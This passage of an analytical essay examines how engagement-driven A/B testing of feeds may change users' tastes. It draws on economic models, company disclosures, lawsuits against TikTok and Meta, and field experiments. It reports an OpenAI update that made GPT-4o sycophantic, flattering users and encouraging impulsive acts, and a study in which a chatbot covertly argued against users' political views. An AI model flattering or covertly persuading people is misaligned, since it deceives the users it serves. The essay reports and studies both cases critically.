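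In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person has an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item in a feed appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. When an item does appeal to it, the person moves straight on to the next item without deciding to. When it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self is still interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* on average, and the time the item takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

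A session therefore has two parts. The considered self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. Adding the parts gives the average length of a session, T, and the considered self's welfare, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

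The considered self can foresee all this, so the person doesn't open the app if S would be negative. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Considered welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement until people suddenly quit. It would also get sessions of 13 items if it kept *p* at zero and found content that held people's considered interest for longer. Welfare would then rise from 5 to 6.5 instead of falling to 2, but an A/B test would show the same 30 per cent gain in both cases.

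Content that appeals to impulse can also be more valuable, so a platform should not necessarily remove everything moreish. If each item were worth 1.5 + 0.5p, welfare would rise to about 6.5 as sessions grew to 11.2 items, then fall to zero as they grew to 19.5, the longest sessions people would accept. The same change in a feed can therefore help people up to a point and harm them beyond it.

The model assumes that people accurately foresee how much they will get out of a visit. Real people vary and misjudge, so a platform would probably lose them a few at a time rather than all at once. The model also assumes that past use doesn't change what people want, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. A post-period would therefore show no lasting change. Once the company restored the old content, sessions would return to 10 items, just as they would if the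 new version had served people better.

### Asking people

The obvious remedy is to ask users what they want. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends designing feeds around people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", using surveys, stated preferences or predictions of either. In Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, Pinterest's chief executive makes a similar distinction, saying that people can't look away from a car crash but most would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another.

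Survey results depend on the question asked. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, compared three survey questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from people in 18 countries. One asked whether a video was worth the person's time, another how well it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped, and the researchers adjusted the results for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

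Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. They also best predicted whether people came back the next day. The company trained a model to predict these answers and used it to adjust the final ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, retention, engagement and measures of content quality all improved.

That makes the question useful to Meta but a poor check on moreish content, because someone who can't stop watching might truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing that weren't true. Asking whether a video was worth the person's time comes closer to what they think on reflection. When a company chooses the question that best predicts return visits, its survey results become more like the engagement data it already has, and so less useful as separate evidence.

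A company can't detect a changed taste by asking users about a single video, though. People who have come to enjoy cooking videos will correctly say that the videos match their interests. To find out whether the feed changed them, the company has to compare their tastes with what they would otherwise have been.

### Predicting changes before a launch

Carroll and colleagues proposed making that comparison before a company releases a new recommender. They represent a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the person chooses as another, xₜ. The dot product of the two is the item's value to that person. Preferences are not in a company's records, so the method infers them:

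1. Engineers train a transformer on records of what the system offered people and what they chose. It estimates each person's next preferences, and a fixed formula for how people choose turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the transformer until its predictions fit the real choices.
2. To try out a new recommender, engineers let it make an offer to a simulated person, use the transformer to predict the choice and the preferences that follow, and repeat.
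3. They compare the resulting path of preferences with paths they have decided to accept, which the paper calls "safe shifts".

The distance from an acceptable path is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

This is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the user has after using the recommender, minus their value under the preferences the user would have had on the acceptable path. The paper uses two such paths, one in which users keep their initial preferences and one in which their preferences change as they would if the system offered items at random. The penalty for departing from these paths trains the recommender to choose items that also have value under both of those sets of preferences, giving each the same weight as the user's current preferences.

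The team tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The table gives the total value of the chosen items over a series of recommendations, measured by each set of preferences. "Short-sighted" recommenders optimize only for the next choice, and "long-term" ones use reinforcement learning.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random offers | Total |
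|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest by users' current tastes, the measure closest to what an A/B test for engagement would capture. But the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes.

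Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's reduction of engagement as slight, but the long-term recommender's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Companies that launch changes for gains of 0.06 per cent are unlikely to accept that voluntarily. The loss may not be inevitable, since the short-sighted recommender's engagement rose slightly with the penalty, although Carroll and colleagues regard that recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

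A real company would have to rely on the learned model of users for both training and evaluation. When the team did the same, the penalty still raised the long-term recommender's true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized total at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made the manipulative recommender look much less harmful than it was.

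The simulation also favours the method in some ways. The team deliberately made its users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, so a recommender gains by shifting users towards those preferences. The team also knew in advance the formula for how users choose, although the estimates held up fairly well when they used a wrong one. With real users, engineers could check the predicted choices against actual ones, but they couldn't check the estimated preferences because they wouldn't know the true ones.

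These simulated users also adopt preferences that suit what they expect the feed to offer. If real users sometimes resist the feed instead, like those in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a model trained on their choices could misclassify resistance as a lack of interest.

### Which preferences are the user's own?

All of these methods need a baseline, and every available baseline already reflects somebody's influence. A person's starting preferences come partly from years of earlier feeds. Using those preferences as the baseline also counts anything the person learns to enjoy as a loss. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same.

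Researchers would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they influence people too. They also draw on a catalogue that creators have filled with whatever earlier versions of the recommender rewarded, so on a platform full of outrage, the random baseline would contain a lot of outrage too.

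An ordinary A/B test compares a new version with the previous one, which may be the worst baseline because it changes with every launch. Suppose each of 200 launches raised people's interest in one topic by 0.5 per cent over the previous version. A topic that began with 10 per cent of their attention would end with 27 per cent, but the first test would show a rise from only 10 to 10.05 per cent. The company could measure the total change if it had kept a holdout group that received none of the 200 launches.

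Kleinberg and colleagues use a different standard, the person's considered preferences. This standard might be needed to tell some changes apart. A feed could get one person interested in chess and another in sports betting, though neither had any interest before and neither would have seen much of the subject in a random feed. Measured against their starting tastes or a random feed, the two changes could look equally bad. Most people would want to distinguish them, and the difference lies in what each person thinks of the change.

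But considered preferences can change as well, so it matters when someone asks users about a change in them. Beforehand, users can't say much about something they have never tried, such as a new game. Afterwards, the feed has helped shape the person answering, and a very effective feed could leave users delighted with its effect on them. Asking at both times is better than asking once. Users' regret, or a deliberate effort to resist the feed, would be stronger evidence against a change than how far their preferences have moved from any baseline. A lack of regret is weaker evidence in the change's favor, because the feed may also have influenced how users feel about it.

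A company could still use the baselines to decide which changes to examine, as Carroll and colleagues also suggest, without training a recommender to minimize those changes. Chess and betting would then both be reviewed, and a person would have to decide that one was fine and the other wasn't.

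## What companies' own tests and records show

These methods need random assignment, years of records, and groups of users kept on old versions. Large platforms have all three but publish little of what they learn. Outsiders know about particular decisions mainly from earnings calls, leaked documents, lawsuits and occasional company post-mortems, which aren't equally reliable. Internal documents show what staff wrote at the time, but legal complaints present what plaintiffs hope to prove, and companies choose what to leave out of their own accounts.

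### What Meta reports to investors

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is open about its goals for ranking changes. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li told investors that revenue depends on delivering "engaging experiences" and on how well the company makes money from that engagement.

Li then described the largest improvement Meta had made with a single ranking release on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. The new model, which draws on more of each person's history, raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15 per cent. If people open the app ten times a day, that is about one more visit per person every 67 days, or 30 million more visits a day across Instagram's two billion daily users.

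The gains from a whole quarter's changes are much larger. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that ranking improvements made that quarter had raised time spent on Reels on Instagram by 10 per cent and video watch time on Facebook in the US and Canada by 9 per cent. These totals are close to the 12.7 per cent that 200 launches would produce at 0.06 per cent each. Li gave no margin of error, though, and didn't explain whether Meta had used a holdout or added up the results of separate tests, which would overstate the gains because of the winner's curse.

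Li called the rises in reshares and time spent after the Reels release "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", which is plausible for a ranking model that uses longer histories. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions also grow by 10 per cent when content becomes moderately moreish, while the user's considered welfare falls by a fifth. Li gave investors no evidence that would distinguish better matching from more moreish content, such as a survey asking users whether their time was well spent or a comparison after both test groups had returned to the same version. The calls are strong evidence that Meta chooses ranking changes to increase engagement, but they aren't evidence either way about whether those changes harm users or alter their tastes.

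The number of rounds of selection is also growing. Li said, without giving a figure, that Meta's ranking agents had produced more launches in the first half of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that three giant transformers ran recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and adverts, and that the company was working to combine them into one (Meta, 2025). A single change could then affect both posts and adverts.

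Some costs of engagement arrive too late for any A/B test to measure. Meta has agreed to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every US state over young people's safety, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, so the maximum payment equals about 26 days' revenue. Of the $18 billion, $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar platform changes and comparable contributions. Meta may have wanted this condition because it could lose users to rivals if it alone made its apps less engaging. The settlement doesn't establish that the platforms caused the harms the states alleged.

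### Facebook's weights on comments and anger

An older case at the same company shows more of what staff knew. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before leaving. The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported on them in autumn 2021.

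The company made the change through its value model, and the new measure of success was still a measure of engagement. According to the Journal, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment as many as thirty, adjusted for how close the people involved were. At thirty points, a 2 per cent chance of a substantial comment counted as much as a 60 per cent chance of a like.

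The Post reported that a Facebook employee had warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. Political parties in Europe later told Facebook's researchers that they had made their posts more negative because negative posts now reached more people. Publishers made similar complaints. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

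Facebook reduced the weight on the angry reaction in its ranking formula in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and the company's data scientists found no effect on how active they were, so by then, at least, the extra weight wasn't measurably increasing engagement. Engineers had set the weight by hand, and Facebook had kept it without requiring a test to show a benefit.

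In a second proposal, Facebook staff wanted to remove a ranking term that raised posts likely to set off long chains of comments and reshares. Facebook removed it for political and health content in 2020. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the removal to other content if that would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions", the metric the company had adopted in 2018. In 2021 Facebook announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares in general when ranking political posts.

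The company defended the original change. It said that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that any ranking method would promote some objectionable posts, which it had teams to deal with.

These documents give good evidence that the weights increased people's exposure to harmful content. They also show an auto-induced distributional shift, because parties and publishers changed what they supplied. They don't show that readers came to like anger more, since readers whose tastes hadn't changed may have responded to angrier posts when the feed showed them.

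### TikTok's withheld safeguard

Facebook staff argued over whether a safer feed was worth the loss in engagement. TikTok kept millions of people on a feed with fewer protections, partly to find out how much engagement a safer feed would lose.

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop feeds from filling up with similar videos on potentially harmful subjects, but left about 10 per cent of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version. The evidence is a 14-page company document from March 2023, which is under court seal but was described by Bloomberg Businessweek in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the test ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". The company called the test a backtest, another name for a holdout.

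The document quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) calls the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and measuring how the safeguard affected the number of daily users and other core metrics. Staff were therefore explicit about the trade-off, at least when they wrote the document.

If TikTok wanted only to confirm that the safeguard worked, it could have left far fewer than 15 million people without it. If watch time varies as much as assumed earlier, comparing a group that large with everyone else could reliably detect a change in time spent of about 0.08 per cent. Detecting a 1 per cent change would have taken only about 80,000 people on the old version. Checking whether the safeguard broke up runs of similar videos would probably have taken even fewer, if it worked as intended. TikTok may have had other reasons for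 a large group, such as studying particular kinds of user.

The group included a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022, about a month after TikTok's system selected his account. TikTok later reviewed the videos he had seen in his last two weeks. Nearly three-quarters had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and almost a tenth broke the company's rules. According to the document, the safeguard was off for his account "by design". One person's history can't show whether the safeguard would have changed what happened.

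Comparing the two groups could show how much the safeguard reduced exposure on average. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, asked TikTok for those results and for the number of minors in each group. They also asked whether the company had ever dropped or altered a safety feature because of its effect on engagement. The published reports contain none of this information. TikTok tested the safeguard like any other launch, leaving one group exposed to a known risk while it measured the effect on its business. The engagement test didn't defeat the safety measure, though, since 90 per cent of users did get it.

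TikTok knew of the general risk, because it had built the safeguard to reduce it. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. According to the senators, it didn't disclose that a group of users would go without the safeguard.

In a court filing quoted by Claims Journal, the company confirmed that its tests may include people who "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The denial has some merit, because people in the holdout got the feed that everyone had used until then, and companies routinely release changes to some users before others. But the argument gets weaker the longer the test runs. Once a company believes a safeguard works well enough to give it to 90% of users, an unfinished trial no longer explains why the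 other 10% don't have it.

It is unsettled whether the law will treat the two situations differently. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use among minors. The House passed its own bill in June without that duty. Compulsive use is hard to regulate through companies' existing tests, because it would register as a gain in a test judged on time spent.

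### New York's allegation about placebo tests

In its lawsuit against TikTok, New York makes a separate claim about people who had asked for a different feed. A judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025) reported, but didn't decide whether the state's claims were true. The state added the claims about these tests in August 2026, and they became public in October.

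TikTok offers a tool called Algo Refresh, which is supposed to reset a person's recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 the company repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, so they believed they had reset their feeds when their recommendations hadn't changed. TikTok then allegedly compared them with people who had the working version, measuring how long each group stayed on the site and the effect on advertising revenue (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

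According to New York, a product manager for digital wellbeing objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that," the manager wrote. The state also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations in court. It told reporters that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

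A placebo group is statistically useful because people who choose to reset their feeds probably differ from those who don't. Giving some users a dummy button lets the company compare two groups who both chose to reset.

TikTok could have avoided the deception by offering the button to a random group of users and comparing all of them with everyone else. This would dilute the effect, since most people never press the button. If 1 per cent of people did, the test would need about 100 times as many people in total, assuming that those who press it vary about as much as everyone else. With about 150 million US users, TikTok probably had enough for this. It could also have told people that their reset would take effect later.

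A reset is an unusually good opportunity to study whether a feed has changed someone's tastes, because it clears the system's record of what the person watched but leaves their interests alone. If people soon rebuilt the same feed, that would suggest the interests were now their own, wherever they came from. If they drifted to other things, the system's records had probably been keeping the old feed the same. The outcomes New York describes are time and revenue, which don't show which of these happened.

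TikTok earlier tested a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports, from a state's complaint, that average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, and that TikTok didn't revisit the issue. A project manager wrote that the goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

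A reduction of a minute and a half is too small to help someone who uses the app for nearly two hours. But it is a 1.4 per cent fall in engagement, more than 20 times the size of gains for which platforms launch changes. If the complaint is right, engagement doesn't decide every launch, because TikTok accepted a loss that was large by its usual standards. But it did so for the sake of its reputation, not teenagers' welfare, and went no further.

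TikTok staff were aware of the wider concerns. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that the company's own research supported many of the worries about children's safety. In its complaint, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts quotes TikTok's head of child safety policy as saying that children watch because the algorithm is "really good", but that this could keep them from other things, including sleep. This concern is about how children spend their time and doesn't imply that their tastes had changed.

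### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI has given the fullest account of a bad launch by any of these companies, though it concerns a chatbot rather than a feed. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

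OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose the update. Engineers train the model by reinforcement learning, using several weighted reward signals, much as a value model combines predictions. They often test small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate that model for launch. Finally, the company runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

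OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while each new signal gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.7.

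| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 | 0 |
| Primary and one new signal | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Primary and two new signals | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Primary and three new signals | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Adding any one or two of the new signals would leave the candid answer ahead, but adding all three would put it behind. An engineer who tested each signal separately would therefore find nothing wrong with the model's choice between these answers.

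OpenAI tested the combination before launch. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test had no measure that showed it in enough detail. Ratings would be a poor way to detect it, since people often like being agreed with. Thumbs-up ratings were also part of both the new training signal and the evidence for launching, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned what OpenAI trained it to do.

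Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers there were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look specifically for flattery. Some testers still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

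The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was OpenAI's decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That seems right about the decision, but the testers' warning was vague. Several were more concerned about tone and style, and a manager could have heard their comments without realizing that the model had become too flattering.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem from early use and feedback, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

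Although OpenAI had full access to the training process, it presents its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed to the problem. Its employees emphasized different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message with unintended effects, and the head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

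Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows a live test favouring a version that the company itself judged worse for users. OpenAI says that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health, but its account doesn't measure any harm to users. It also doesn't show that users' preferences shifted. People could have liked the flattery immediately, with no change in what they wanted, and most had the update for only a few days. The return to the old model gave OpenAI something like a post-period, in which it could compare people from the A/B test, who had used the flattering version for longer, with everyone else. If the test group had then rated candid answers lower than other users did, that would have suggested a change in what they expected from a chatbot. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

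OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B results are good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes try a model first with volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

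Unlike the agents at YouTube and Meta, which take decisions away from people, these rules give people more say. They should help with faults that show up in a conversation, but only if testers notice the fault and can name it. In April 2025, even experienced testers could say only that something felt off while using the model.

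## What outside experiments show about tastes and opinions

No company in these cases reported measuring whether its users had come to want different things. Independent researchers have tried to measure something close to that. They usually can't change a platform's ranking, so they pay people to switch their feed settings or ask them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts as the page loads. Most of these experiments measure political opinion, whereas selection for engagement would act on taste in content. The results on opinion still show whether a few weeks with a different feed can change people, and roughly how much.

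### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics replace the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one for some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, followed these users for up to three months. They spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language, as Guess and colleagues report. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments with Meta cut the number of reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and these didn't change attitudes either, according to the podcast page for Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

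Researchers can make a similar comparison on X without the company's help, because users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users in summer 2023 to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

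| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative content and reduced posts from news organizations from 27 per cent of the feed to 11 per cent.

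Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. When they checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it.

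The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance, because the published estimates for political views differ from a symmetrical result by about three standard errors. It is harder to rule out a difference between the two groups of users. The ranked feed is the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it and may react differently to the same posts. Many had presumably seen the ranked feed before and left it. If one period with the algorithm were enough to have a permanent effect, some of them should already have shown that effect when the experiment began. However, they may have used an earlier version of the algorithm, from before Elon Musk bought the company.

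### Reordering posts within the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much hostile political content people saw in their X feeds, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. A browser extension then moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

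People who saw 91 per cent less partisan animosity in their feeds felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group did. People who saw 23 per cent more felt 2.5 degrees cooler than their own control group. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, summarizes this as a shift of two points in either direction. Both estimates are uncertain (the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees), but it's reassuring that two separate groups moved in opposite directions. Surveys within the feed also found that anger rose or fell by about five points on a similar scale. By the end, the emotions people reported did not differ significantly. The team measured attitudes to the other party only the next day, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

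The number of sessions and the rates of likes and reshares didn't change significantly. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published analysis, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X. A platform can't infer much from either finding about what its own A/B test would show, because the reduced-exposure experiment had about 360 people in each group. Under the earlier assumption about how much watch time varies, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 20 per cent or more in time spent, and platforms launch changes for gains hundreds of times smaller.

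*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods in a much longer experiment, using a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some of the methods moved constructive posts up or toxic posts down. Others inserted news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the methods reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own. The methods had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

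Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If the rise is real, years of testing had not found the ranking that keeps people on X longest, and an A/B test judged on time could have favoured a less polarizing feed. People might not have liked that feed better, though. Across the experiment, people's reports of their experiences on social media got slightly worse, mainly with the method that added news and one that showed posts challenging stereotypes of the two parties. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the team couldn't tell whether people offset these changes by using their phones more or less.

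Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could write the whole algorithm themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users around the 2024 election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed people about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. People given the engagement feed came to see others in their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

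The team also tested a feed that gave less space to extreme and very frequent posters. After the election, people with this feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did.

### What people click on and what they say they want

A ranking algorithm might show people angry posts because people want to see them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the top ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

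The political tweets in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the feed of recent tweets (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about the other party. Overall, readers wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that picked the feed with higher engagement would therefore pick the one whose political tweets users said they wanted less.

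Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content would predict this without any change in people's preferences. Milli and colleagues measured each person's reactions at a single point in time, so their data can't show whether the ranked feed had changed those preferences over the years.

They also built a third feed from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the other party. Asking people what they want could therefore make their feeds more pleasant but more one-sided, although the team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

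### How much of what people watch is their own choice

Video recommendations had limited effects on opinions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They were testing whether recommendations lead people towards extreme views, as YouTube's algorithm, long the main example, supposedly did. They built their own version of a video site and gave some participants recommendations designed to create a filter bubble or to become steadily more extreme. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments reveal little about the effects of years of use.

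Other researchers have asked how much the algorithm adds to what people would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, programmed bots to watch the same videos as real users. One bot then kept copying the user's choices while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. If the copying bot ended up with more partisan videos than the others, the difference came from the user's choices.

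Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence. When a bot switched from partisan to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, whatever the bot had watched before. The homepage changed more slowly.

Other evidence supports this demand-based explanation. Milli and colleagues cite studies showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through their subscriptions or links from other sites. An audit of YouTube's short videos, reported in Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025), found that recommendations tended to lead from political videos to ordinary entertainment. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*,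 Hosseinmardi says that users have considerable agency and may have watched "the same content, or worse, even without any recommendations".

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations push most people towards extremes, but weaker evidence against the claim that selection changes tastes. Researchers can use bots to measure what the algorithm offers, but bots have no tastes for it to change. The bots also copied the viewing histories of people who had already used YouTube, so any earlier influence on those people is counted as their own preference. Gauthier and colleagues found that an algorithm can affect even a deliberate choice such as whom to follow, so a subscription is weaker evidence of independent demand than it seems.

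The demand-based explanation could also be right about nearly all viewing while selection by A/B tests still had an effect, because the tests act on the differences between versions. In the earlier example with invented figures, changed tastes accounted for only about 1 per cent of watch time. An audit that attributed 99 per cent of viewing to existing preferences would be consistent with that example.

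The bots' results could also help companies distinguish a changed taste from the effect of viewing history. If a sidebar adapts within 30 videos, a company could return both groups to the same version, ignore the first 30 or so sidebar choices, and see whether a difference remains. This wouldn't work for the homepage, which adapts more slowly, or for users who keep choosing the same kind of video and so keep getting similar recommendations.

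### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Short experiments might miss a system's gradual influence on its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested for this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they had built. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against each person's view.

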